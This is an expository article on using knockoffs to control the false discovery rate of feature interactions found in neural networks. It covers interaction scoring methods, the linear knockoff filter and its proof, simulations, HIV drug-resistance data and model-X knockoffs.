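# Controlling the false discovery rate of feature interactions found in neural networks with knockoffs

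## What an interaction is, and what counts as a false one

Neural networks and other machine learning models predict a response, such as disease progression, from measured features, such as age, blood pressure and body mass index. Researchers often want to know which features act jointly, since a joint effect can point to a mechanism, such as genes working together in a pathway. Several methods use a trained network to rank feature pairs by how strongly each pair seems to interact, but the ranking does not show how many of the top pairs are spurious.

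Knockoffs are one way to estimate that number. The analyst generates these synthetic copies of the features without looking at the response, then uses them as a control group. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for selecting single features in linear regression. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) applied them to pairs of features in neural networks, and *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other kinds of model under the name Diamond. What these procedures achieve depends on how one defines an interaction and a false interaction.

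### Interactions and main effects

Let f be a function of the features x₁, …, xₚ. Two features xᵢ and xⱼ interact in f, or more fully have a non-additive interaction, if f cannot be written as the sum of a function that leaves out xᵢ and a function that leaves out xⱼ.

There is a simple check. Choose two values, a and a′, for the first feature and two values, b and b′, for the second, hold all other features fixed, and compute

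f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

If f is a sum of the permitted kind, the result is zero for every choice of values. For the product x₁x₂, the result is (a − a′)(b − b′), which is nonzero whenever a ≠ a′ and b ≠ b′, so x₁ and x₂ interact. For example, raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the product when x₂ is 2, and 10 when x₂ is 10. The function log(x₁x₂), with positive inputs, also contains a product but has no interaction, because it equals log x₁ + log x₂ and the four terms cancel. Each of these logarithms is a main effect, the part of a feature's influence that does not depend on the other features.

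Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the response. An analyst who predicts a quantity equal to x₁x₂ will find an interaction, but one who predicts its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, will not.

Larger groups of features can interact too. Tsang, Cheng and Liu note in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) that a group can interact only if all its subgroups do. The product x₁x₂x₃ therefore contains three interacting pairs, and simulation studies of pairs count all three.

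### From a trained network to a ranked list

Neural Interaction Detection, the method of Tsang and colleagues, illustrates how a ranking is produced. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which makes the inputs interact. Two features can interact in the network only if both feed into a common hidden unit. This condition alone rarely excludes any pair, because the weights of a trained network are generally nonzero.

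The method therefore scores each pair of features. For each unit in the first layer, it takes the smaller of the two features' weights (in absolute value) and multiplies it by a measure of the unit's influence on the output, then adds up the results over all units. It uses the smaller weight because two features cannot interact at a unit where one of them has zero weight. Other interaction scores measure how the network's sensitivity to one feature changes with the value of the other. With either kind of score, 30 features give 435 pairs, and few of the scores are exactly zero.

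On ten synthetic functions with known interactions, the ranking reached an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.72 for analysis of variance, the classical method. But AUC measures only the order of the pairs, not where the list should stop. To choose a stopping point, Tsang and colleagues add the top-ranked interactions one by one to a simpler model until its accuracy on held-out data levels off. This gave a median of 2 interactions for a dataset of California house prices and 12 for one of bicycle rentals. The rule finds how many interactions a good prediction needs, not how many are real, so it can include spurious interactions and leave out weak but real ones.

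A network can also represent main effects as spurious interactions. Tsang and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each feature its own small network. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one test function but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where the small networks absorbed part of a real interaction. In the DeepROCK paper, Chen and colleagues also object that the user picks the cut-off in the ranking arbitrarily, and that tiny perturbations of the input data can change the ranking dramatically.

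### Interactions in large language models

Recent methods for large language models do not control the error rate either. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's output on a single input. It masks subsets of the input's words, records the output for each masked version, and treats the output as a function of which words remain. An input of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, far too many to try, so SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses an error-correcting code to choose masks from which it can recover the large ones. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the joint effect of "never" and "fails", which methods that score each word separately do not identify.

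*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about a tenth of the model calls. They observed that when a large group of words interacts, its subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees capture this structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the fitted trees.

Neither paper reports a false discovery rate, a p-value or a confidence interval for the interactions it finds. Their main measure is faithfulness, which is how much of the variation in the model's output on fresh masks the recovered interactions explain. For SPEX, this ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 on film reviews, depending on their length, and from 0.48 to 0.67 on a reading comprehension test. High faithfulness limits the total error over all interactions but does not measure how many of them are spurious. ProxySPEX shortens its list by keeping the k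 largest terms, and about 200 are enough to preserve faithfulness.

Kang and colleagues also compared their interactions with sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations don't show how the marked sentences combine. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct check in the developers' own overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. GPT-4o mini answered an altered trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time, and they used SPEX to trace the failure to a joint effect of four words: "trolley" (twice), "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" alone with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence for one interaction, but it doesn't show what share of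 a whole list would pass the same test.

### False discovery proportion, FDR and power

The false discovery proportion is the share of selected items that are false. If a procedure selects 20 pairs and 3 are false, the proportion is 3/20 = 0.15. It is defined as zero when the procedure selects nothing.

In a real analysis this proportion is unknown because nobody knows which pairs are false, so a procedure can only guarantee something about its average. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the false discovery proportion over repetitions of the whole analysis, with new data and a newly trained network each time. The user chooses a target level q, often 0.1 or 0.2, and the procedure controls the FDR at that level if the FDR is at most q.

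Controlling the FDR at q = 0.2 limits the average proportion of false pairs over repeated analyses, so a single analysis can still return 8 false pairs out of 20 if the proportion is low enough in others. A procedure that returns no pairs nine times out of ten and one false pair the tenth time has an FDR of 0.1, even though every pair it returns is false. An FDR of 0.2 also doesn't mean that each selected pair has a 20% chance of being false, because most of the errors may be near the bottom of the list.

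A procedure that never selects anything has an FDR of zero, so the FDR should be considered together with power, the expected share of the true pairs that a procedure selects. If there are 25 true pairs and the list above contains 17 of them, the share in that analysis is 0.68. Studies of feature selection usually report both, as *GRIP2* (2026) does for a knockoff method that selects single features.

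### Why p-values are hard to obtain

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure of 1995. It requires a p-value for every pair, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the pair did not interact. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the first k pairs. With 435 pairs and q = 0.2, the 20th p-value meets this condition if it is at most about 0.009.

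The arithmetic is easy, but the p-values are hard to obtain. To compute one, the analyst must know how the score of a non-interacting pair varies across datasets and training runs. Statistical theory gives the corresponding distribution for a coefficient in a linear regression. But a network's interaction score also depends on the architecture, the random starting weights, when training stops, and the main effects of the two features. Chen and colleagues wrote in the DeepROCK paper that they knew of no method that yields meaningful p-values for interactions in deep networks.

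*SAILS* (2026) applies a classical F-test to quantities computed from a fitted model, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values. The test assumes independent Gaussian errors, but these quantities contain no added noise, so *SAILS* treats its p-values as a heuristic. For single features, *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) points out that the usual normal approximation fails when the true importance is zero, which is the case assumed when computing a p-value.

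One can also shuffle the data many times to see what scores arise by chance. In the Diamond paper, Chen and colleagues tested a permutation procedure designed for neural networks and published in 2022, using ten simulated datasets and a target FDR of 0.2. Neither Benjamini-Hochberg nor a stricter variant that tolerates any dependence among the p-values controlled the FDR when applied to the procedure's p-values. Chen and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and tested only one permutation procedure.

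Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, construct confidence intervals instead. They measure how much the prediction error grows when they train a model without feature j, without feature k, and without both. Their score is the sum of the first two increases minus the third. The basic method needs the full model plus one model for every feature and every pair, or 466 models for 30 features. A version that needs less computation works only for ensembles of models trained on small random portions of the data. The intervals are valid for large samples, but computing one for each pair does not by itself control the error rate of a list of selected pairs. Little and colleagues present their intervals as the first statistical inference for interactions, overlooking the permutation p-values of 2022.

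Theory is further along for single features than for interactions. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) proves approximate FDR control for single features in a broad class of deep networks as the number of features grows, but the result does not extend to pairs.

### Three meanings of a false pair

All these definitions take for granted that a pair is either true or false. In this literature "false" can mean at least three things:

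- The trained function contains no interaction between the two features.
- The true relation, i.e., the expected response given the features, contains no interaction between them.
- At least one of the two features is irrelevant: once all other features are known, it tells nothing more about the response.

A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose the features are independent and the response is x₁x₂ + x₃ plus noise, so x₄ is irrelevant. Suppose also that a network trained on a limited sample has learned the function 0.9x₁x₂ + x₃ + 0.05x₃x₄.

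| Pair | In the trained function | In the true relation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | interaction | interaction | both relevant |
| x₁ and x₃ | no interaction | no interaction | both relevant |
| x₃ and x₄ | interaction | no interaction | x₄ irrelevant |

The interaction between x₃ and x₄ is present in the network but not in the data, so reporting it would be correct only as a description of the network. The features x₁ and x₃ don't interact in either, yet the pair passes a test that checks only whether both features matter. If training had stopped before the network learned the interaction between x₁ and x₂, the network would lack that interaction even though it exists in the data.

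The first kind of disagreement occurs in practice. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) describes experiments in which fitted XGBoost models (boosted decision trees) contained interactions that the data lacked, each about a seventh as strong as that of the true pair. Tests of the model's interactions correctly detected them, but almost all of the interactions on the resulting lists were absent from the data.

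A pair that contains an irrelevant feature is false by relevance and also by the true relation, because the expected response does not depend on that feature once the others are known. A pair of relevant features can still be false by the true relation, because their effects may simply add. Suppose that 3 of the 20 selected pairs contain an irrelevant feature and that another 5 join relevant features that do not interact. The false discovery proportion is then 0.15 by relevance and 0.40 by the true relation. A guarantee that covers only relevance does not count those 5 pairs as false discoveries.

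The simulations in the Diamond paper include a procedure that makes this substitution. It estimates an FDR for each feature and assigns each pair the larger of its two features' values. The procedure did not control the FDR when judged against the interactions in the formulas that generated the data.

### Claims about the network and claims about the data

SPEX examines a model that is already in use, and its results are claims about that model. The knockoff procedures DeepROCK and Diamond instead train a new model on 2p inputs, the p original features and their p knockoffs, because a knockoff can serve as a control only if it has had the same chance as the original to influence the model. A bank therefore cannot run these procedures on its existing credit model. It has to train another model with twice as many inputs and examine that one.

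The hypotheses also concern the data more than the network. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the joint distribution of features and response, and training a network doesn't change it. In their simulations, both papers count a pair as a true interaction if the two features interact in the formula that generated the data. The network is used to produce scores, and a poor network reduces statistical power.

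The papers do not always separate claims about the model from claims about the data. In the Diamond paper, Chen and colleagues say they aim to interpret the fitted model, and suggest that the method can help diagnose biases in machine learning models. A list of interactions that hold in the data supports that use only indirectly. The deployed model may have missed some of them, and it may contain others that the data do not support, which matter most when looking for bias.

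## The knockoff filter in linear regression

For linear regression, there is an exact proof that knockoffs control the FDR. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, assume that the data follow the model

y = Xβ + z.

Here y contains the n responses, X is a table with n rows (observations) and p columns (features), β contains p unknown coefficients, and z is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance for every observation. A feature is irrelevant if its coefficient is zero. The data must include at least as many observations as features, because otherwise different sets of coefficients fit equally well and it is unclear which coefficients are zero. The analyst does not need to know the noise variance or the number of relevant features.

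The knockoff filter constructs a knockoff for each feature, compares the two in a regression, and then sets a cut-off for the results.

### Constructing the knockoffs

In this version the features are fixed numbers, so the knockoffs have to reproduce their correlations and not a probability distribution. Scale every column of X to length 1, and let Σ = XᵀX be the matrix of inner products between columns, which are correlations if the columns also have mean zero. The table of knockoffs, X̃, must satisfy

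X̃ᵀX̃ = Σ and XᵀX̃ = Σ − diag(s),

where s is a list of p nonnegative numbers. By the first equation, two knockoffs are as strongly correlated as their originals. By the second, the knockoff of feature j has the same correlation with every other feature k as feature j itself has. Only the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is free. It equals 1 − sⱼ, and the analyst wants it to be small, since a knockoff that closely resembles a relevant feature predicts the response almost as well.

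Suitable knockoffs exist only if 2Σ − diag(s) has no negative eigenvalue, which limits how large the numbers in s can be. A simple choice is to give every feature the same s, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so s = 0.2 and each feature has a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff. For uncorrelated features, s = 1 and this correlation is zero. Alternatively, the analyst can use semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization, to minimize the average correlation between features and their knockoffs.

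Once s is fixed, the knockoffs are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹diag(s)) + ŨC.

The first term is a combination of the original features. In the second, Ũ has p columns of length 1 that are perpendicular to the features and to one another, and C is a matrix chosen to give the knockoffs the required inner products. These p extra directions exist only if n ≥ 2p. If n is between p and 2p, the analyst can add 2p − n artificial observations, with zeros for the features and simulated noise for the response. This requires estimating the noise variance, which makes the guarantee approximate.

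Shuffling the rows of X and using the shuffled columns as controls is easier than constructing knockoffs, but it underestimates the number of false selections. The shuffled columns keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the original features. In a regression, an irrelevant feature that is correlated with relevant ones can pick up part of their effect, but its shuffled copy cannot. Barber and Candès tested this with 300 observations of 100 features, 30 of them relevant, and a correlation of 0.3 between any two features. At q = 0.2, shuffled copies gave an FDR of 45.61%, and knockoffs gave 12.29%.

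### Comparing each feature with its knockoff

The comparison uses the lasso, a form of linear regression that minimizes

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁,

where ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the penalty λ is very large, all coefficients are zero. As λ decreases, features enter the model, usually starting with those that explain the response best.

The analyst fits the lasso to the p original features and their p knockoffs. Let Zⱼ be the largest penalty λ at which feature j has a nonzero coefficient, and let Z̃ⱼ be the same for its knockoff. The knockoff statistic Wⱼ has the magnitude of the larger of the two, and is positive if Zⱼ is larger and negative if Z̃ⱼ is larger. For example, if Zⱼ = 7 and Z̃ⱼ = 2, then Wⱼ = 7. If Zⱼ = 1 and Z̃ⱼ = 3, then Wⱼ = −3.

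Other statistics also work, for example the difference between the absolute coefficients of feature and knockoff at a fixed λ. Barber and Candès require only two properties:

- Swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of its W and changes nothing else.
- W depends on the data only through the inner products of the 2p columns with one another and with y.

The second property is needed because the construction preserves only inner products, not individual rows. It rules out some common practices, such as choosing λ by cross-validation, which splits the data by rows (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022, *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*).

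### Choosing the threshold

An irrelevant feature is as likely to enter the model after its knockoff as before it, so the number of knockoffs that enter before their originals is roughly the number of irrelevant features that enter before their knockoffs. The talk slides *Controlling false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) illustrate this with 500 simulated features. At one value of λ, the lasso selected 49 original features and 24 knockoffs, which suggests that about 24 of the 49 were false discoveries.

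The filter applies the same reasoning to W. For a threshold t, it would select the features with Wⱼ ≥ t, and it estimates their false discovery proportion as

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t).

The filter tries every nonzero |Wⱼ| as a threshold and uses the smallest one, T, at which this estimate is at most q. If no threshold meets this condition, it selects nothing. Barber and Candès call this procedure knockoff+ and also study a version without the added 1.

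Suppose that ten features have W = 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2, 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and that q = 0.2.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimate without the added 1 | Estimate with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
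| 1.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

With the added 1, only t = 4 meets the target, and the filter selects five features. Without it, the smallest threshold that meets the target is 1.5, and the filter selects seven.

The filter selects the same features as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does when it is applied to the following values as if they were p-values. Each feature j with Wⱼ > 0 gets the value (1 + number of features with W ≤ −Wⱼ)/p, and every other feature gets the value 1. In the example, the top five features have the value 1/10, which equals the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for fifth place, 5 × 0.2/10. These values are not valid p-values individually, since an irrelevant feature with a large |W| gets a very small value about half the time. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (2026) proves an equivalence of this kind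 for a more general rule that allows several controls per hypothesis.

### Why the signs of irrelevant features are coin flips

The proof of FDR control relies on the fact that, given the magnitudes of all the W's and the signs of the W's for relevant features, the signs of the W's for irrelevant features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

This holds because W depends only on two sets of inner products, and swapping an irrelevant feature j with its knockoff does not change the distribution of either.

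Swapping a feature j that has βⱼ = 0 with its knockoff leaves the inner products among the 2p columns unchanged by construction. The inner products between the columns and y are Gaussian, and their covariances are σ² times the inner products among the columns, where σ² is the noise variance, so these covariances stay the same too. Their means also stay the same. The mean of Xⱼᵀy is the sum of XⱼᵀXₖβₖ over all features k. The term for k = j is zero because βⱼ = 0, and in every other term the knockoff has the same inner product with Xₖ as the original, so X̃ⱼᵀy has the same mean.

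W therefore has the same distribution before and after the swap. But the swap reverses the sign of Wⱼ, so that sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the magnitudes of the entries of W and the signs of the other entries. The same argument applies to swapping any set of irrelevant features with their knockoffs at once, so the signs of their entries are independent.

For a relevant feature, the means of Xⱼᵀy and X̃ⱼᵀy differ by sⱼβⱼ. Only this difference distinguishes the feature from its knockoff, so a small sⱼ reduces power even when βⱼ is large.

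The argument assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise. Model-X knockoffs later removed these assumptions by treating the features as random. The coin-flip property fails for pairs of features.

### Why the threshold can depend on the data

Let V⁺(t) be the number of irrelevant features with W ≥ t, V⁻(t) the number with W ≤ −t, and R(t) the number of all features with W ≥ t. If the filter selects anything, the false discovery proportion is V⁺(T)/R(T), which can be written as

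V⁺/R = (1 + V⁻)/R × V⁺/(1 + V⁻),

with every count taken at T. The first factor is at most q, because V⁻ is no larger than the number of all features with W ≤ −T and the filter chose T to keep the estimate at or below q. It remains to show that the second factor, M = V⁺/(1 + V⁻), has an expected value of at most 1.

For a threshold fixed in advance, this follows from the coin flips. But the filter chooses a threshold at which the estimate is low, so it might tend to stop where irrelevant features happen to have few negative signs. Barber and Candès rule this out by showing that M is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given what is known so far, is at most its current value.

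Raise t from zero, so that the irrelevant features drop out one at a time, starting with the smallest |W|. Suppose that a positive and b negative ones remain. Since the signs are coin flips, every arrangement of these signs is equally likely, and the next feature to drop out is positive with probability a/(a + b). In that case M becomes (a − 1)/(1 + b), and otherwise it becomes a/b. For b > 0, its expected value after the step is

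a/(a + b) × (a − 1)/(1 + b) + b/(a + b) × a/b = a/(1 + b),

which is the value it had before. If b = 0, M can only fall, from a to a − 1.

By the optional stopping theorem, the expected value of such a quantity when we stop cannot exceed its starting value if the stopping rule uses only what is known at each step. The filter meets this condition because it decides whether to stop at t from the numbers of positive and negative W's that remain. At t = 0, V⁺ is the number of heads in N fair coin tosses, where N is the number of irrelevant features. The expected value of M is then 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is below 1, so the FDR is at most q.

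The result holds for any sample size that the model allows, any coefficients, and any correlations between the features, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

### What the added 1 changes

Without the added 1, the filter controls a modified FDR:

the expected value of V/(R + 1/q) is at most q,

where V is the number of false selections and R the number of all selections. The proof is almost the same. The threshold now ensures only that V⁻ ≤ qR, so 1 + V⁻ is at most 1 + qR, which equals q(R + 1/q).

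At q = 0.2, the modified version adds 5 to the denominator. If 20 of 100 selected features are false, this makes little difference (0.19 instead of 0.20). If 2 of 7 are false, it lowers the proportion from 0.29 to 0.17, so for short lists the guarantee is much weaker than FDR control. In the worst case, every feature in the dataset is irrelevant. The W with the largest magnitude is then positive half the time, and whenever it is, the version without the added 1 selects at least that feature. All of its selections are false, so its FDR is at least 0.5 whatever the target.

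Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, examined whether a constant smaller than 1 would still control the FDR. At q = 0.2, every constant above 0.8 and up to 1 gives the same selections, because the number of selected features is a whole number. For any constant of 0.8 or less, they construct a case where the FDR exceeds the target. Similar results hold at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so at these common targets no smaller constant can increase power while guaranteeing FDR control. The failures require a carefully arranged mix of true and false hypotheses, but in simulations at q = 0.05 they appeared with about 300 hypotheses.

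Rajchert and Keich also point out that the approach is older than knockoffs. Researchers who identify proteins by mass spectrometry had long compared each "target" score with a "decoy" score and used the number of winning decoys to estimate the number of false targets. The proof by Barber and Candès covers this procedure if it adds 1 to the number of winning decoys.

### When there are few strong features

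Because of the added 1, the numerator of the estimate is never below 1, so the estimate can be at most q only if the filter selects at least 1/q features. At q = 0.2 it selects at least five features or none, and at q = 0.1 at least ten or none. In the example above, only eight features have a positive W, so at q = 0.1 the filter selects nothing, however large the top values are. Without the added 1, it would select five.

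Luo and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of 200 clinical trials. Each trial compares five drugs with a shared control group, and only 10 of the 1,000 drug effects are real. At q = 0.2, the knockoff filter has far more power than Benjamini-Hochberg. At q = 0.05, Benjamini-Hochberg has far more power, because the knockoff filter would have to select at least 20 effects to select any, twice the number of real ones.

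Calibrated knockoffs keep every feature that the filter selects and apply a further test to the others. When the filter selects nothing, it uses none of the error rate that the target allows, so the further test can use it. The combined procedure controls the FDR under the same assumptions and is never less powerful than the original filter, but it takes more computation.

Strong correlations between features cause a separate problem that calibration only partly solves. They can force most knockoffs to be nearly identical to their originals, so even strong features often have a negative W. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that, in a large trial comparing many treatments with one control group, the best possible knockoff method of this kind has much less power than the Bonferroni correction, which is simple and usually very cautious.

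### Simulations

In their main simulation, Barber and Candès generated 3,000 observations of 1,000 independent features, 30 of them relevant. The relevant features had coefficients of 3.5 or −3.5, about as large as the strongest apparent effect that noise alone would produce among 1,000 features. The target false discovery rate was q = 0.2. The table shows averages over 600 trials, using knockoffs constructed by semidefinite programming.

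| Method | FDR | Power | Proven to control the FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs with the added 1 | 15.05% | 61.54% | yes |
| Knockoffs without the added 1 | 18.72% | 67.50% | no |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 18.70% | 48.88% | no |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, corrected for any dependence | 2.20% | 19.09% | yes |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, with noise added to make the estimates independent | 18.79% | 2.33% | yes |

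With the added 1, the filter found about 18 of the 30 relevant features on average, compared with about 15 for Benjamini-Hochberg. The two variants of Benjamini-Hochberg that have a proof for this setting found far fewer.

The advantage comes largely from the lasso, which works well when most coefficients are zero. The p-values for Benjamini-Hochberg came from ordinary least squares, which does not use this sparsity. With only 10 relevant features, the knockoff filter without the added 1 had a power of 58.60%, compared with 33.90% for Benjamini-Hochberg, but the gap closed as the number of relevant features rose towards 200. When the features were exactly uncorrelated in the sample, the two methods had nearly the same power.

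Barber and Candès also varied the correlation between neighboring features from 0 to 0.9. All the methods lost power as the correlation rose. With the added 1, the filter kept the FDR below 20% throughout. Without it, the FDR reached 26.67% at a correlation of 0.9. The lists were short at that correlation, and the modified FDR is a poor substitute for the FDR there.

### Drug resistance in HIV

Barber and Candès applied the filter to HIV data. The response is the virus's resistance to a drug, and each feature records whether a sample has a particular mutation. They analyzed 15 drugs separately, using mutations that appeared at least three times. For the drug APV, they had 768 samples and 201 mutations. For TDF, they had 353 samples and 218 mutations, which is fewer than two samples per mutation, so they had to add artificial observations.

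Nobody knows exactly which mutations cause resistance. As an approximate check, they used a list from a separate study of mutations that are more common in patients who have taken drugs of the same class. Janson and Su (2015), in *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs*, repeated the analysis at q = 0.2 for 16 drugs, with mutations that appeared at least five times, and published the counts. These are some of their results:

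| Drug | Selected mutations | Of these, on the list |
|---|---|---|
| LPV | 18 | 17 |
| ATV | 28 | 22 |
| APV | 29 | 19 |
| ABC | 35 | 16 |
| NVP | 23 | 10 |
| TDF | 6 | 6 |
| DDI | 2 | 2 |

Averaged over all 16 drugs, 32% of the selected mutations were not on the list, well above the target of 20%. Janson and Su note that the list may omit important mutations, so some of these selections could be correct, and the excess does not prove that the filter failed. The two selections for DDI also show that they used the version without the added 1, which controls only the modified FDR. At q = 0.2, the version with the added 1 selects either no features or at least five.

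The noise in real data may also not be Gaussian. Barber and Candès tested the filter on simulated data with heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are common, and with features that were mostly zero, as rare mutations are. At a target of 20%, the FDR was 20.31% with the added 1 and 25.72% without it, compared with 25.47% for Benjamini-Hochberg. The filter with the added 1 stayed close to its target in this one difficult setting, even though the proof's assumptions did not hold.

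## Model-X knockoffs, which need no model of the response

The knockoff filter for linear regression assumes a linear model, Gaussian noise and at least as many observations as features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which need none of these assumptions. They allow any relation between the features and the response, and any number of features, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features, and the observations must be independent draws from one population.

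This exchange makes sense when researchers understand the features better than the response. In genetic crossing experiments, for example, the design determines how the genetic markers vary. In other fields, many studies have recorded the same features with different responses, so there is far more data on the features than on any one response.

The alternative is to compute p-values, which is difficult even for models much simpler than neural networks. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations of 200 features. The standard p-value for an irrelevant feature fell below 0.001 in 2.27% of the simulations, more than 20 times as often as it should. With 3,000 observations of 1,000 features, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to such p-values had an FDR above 50% when the target was 10%, while model-X knockoffs stayed near the target.

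### Irrelevant features

As before, a feature Xⱼ is irrelevant if the response Y is independent of it given all the other features. In both linear and logistic regression, this means its coefficient is zero, as long as the other features never determine Xⱼ exactly.

The definition also covers features that act only through an interaction. If we toss two fair coins and let Y be 1 when exactly one lands heads, each coin alone is independent of Y, so testing one feature at a time detects neither. But once we know one coin's result, the other determines Y, so both are relevant.

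If X₃ is exactly X₁ − X₂, any two of the three features determine the third, so all three count as irrelevant, even if Y depends strongly on X₁ + X₂.

### The two properties of model-X knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs X̃₁, …, X̃ₚ must have two properties:

- **Exchangeability.** Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
- **No extra information.** Given the features, the knockoffs are independent of the response. This holds automatically if the analyst generates them without looking at the response.

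With three features, for example, swapping the second and third with their knockoffs turns (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) into (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃), and both lists must have the same distribution. Model-X knockoffs must reproduce the whole distribution of the features, including any skewness, heavy tails or nonlinear dependence, whereas knockoffs in the linear case had to reproduce only inner products.

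Exchangeability concerns only the features and knockoffs, but for irrelevant features it extends to the response. Suppose that X₁ is irrelevant and we swap it with X̃₁. By exchangeability, the joint distribution of features and knockoffs stays the same. Given the features and knockoffs, Y depends only on X₂, …, Xₚ, because the second property rules out the knockoffs and X₁ is irrelevant. The swap does not move X₂, …, Xₚ, so the joint distribution of features, knockoffs and response also stays the same. We can repeat the argument for every other irrelevant feature.

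### Why almost any importance score works

Suppose a procedure takes the 2p columns and the response and returns a score Zⱼ for each feature and Z̃ⱼ for its knockoff. Swapping a feature's column with its knockoff's column must swap their two scores and leave all other scores unchanged. The knockoff statistic Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ then changes sign under the swap.

For an irrelevant feature, the swap does not change the distribution of the data, so Wⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative. This is the coin-flip property from the linear case, so the same threshold and proof apply. With the added 1, the FDR is therefore at most q for any sample size, any number of features and any relation between features and response, which is the model-X theorem. Without the added 1, the filter controls the modified FDR.

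The argument does not depend on the form of the model that produces the scores. The analyst can therefore choose the lasso penalty by cross-validation, which the linear version does not allow. They can also fit both a lasso and a random forest and take the scores from whichever predicts better on held-out data, or use a Bayesian model whose prior turns out to be wrong. A poor model reduces power but does not raise the FDR above q.

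This guarantee fails if the procedure treats originals and knockoffs differently. If it penalizes knockoffs more heavily, or a neural network starts with larger weights on the originals, irrelevant features will tend to score higher than their knockoffs, and W will be positive too often.

An analyst who knows the distribution of the features can also compute valid p-values. The conditional randomization test draws new values of one feature given the others, recomputes that feature's score, and repeats this many times to see what scores arise by chance. In a simulation with 400 observations of 600 features, Candès and colleagues found that this test had more power than knockoffs. But it took about three years of computing time on a single processor, compared with six hours for knockoffs, which need only one fit.

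### Knockoffs for Gaussian features

Suppose that the features are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ. Draw the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with

mean X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s) and covariance 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s),

where X is one observation, written as a row. The correlations are then the same as in the linear construction, including 1 − sⱼ between each feature and its own knockoff, and the same limit on s applies. Swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves all the correlations unchanged, and since they determine a Gaussian distribution with these means and variances, the knockoffs are exchangeable.

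Take two features with a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and 0.2, so the largest equal choice is s = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The correlations are then:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X̃₁ | X̃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| X₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X̃₁ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| X̃₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Substituting s = 0.4 into the formulas gives

X̃₁ = −(1/9)X₁ + (8/9)X₂ + e and X̃₂ = (8/9)X₁ − (1/9)X₂ + e,

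where e is Gaussian noise with variance 16/45, or about 0.36, and is the same for both knockoffs. For an observation with X₁ = 1.8 and X₂ = 0.9, the knockoffs are 0.6 + e and 1.5 + e.

As in the linear case, a small s reduces power. If Y equals βX₁ plus noise, its covariances with X₁ and X̃₁ differ by only 0.4β, compared with β for uncorrelated features. At this value of s, X₁ + X̃₁ equals X₂ + X̃₂, so a model can reconstruct X₁ from the other three columns. A smaller s avoids this but makes each knockoff more like its original.

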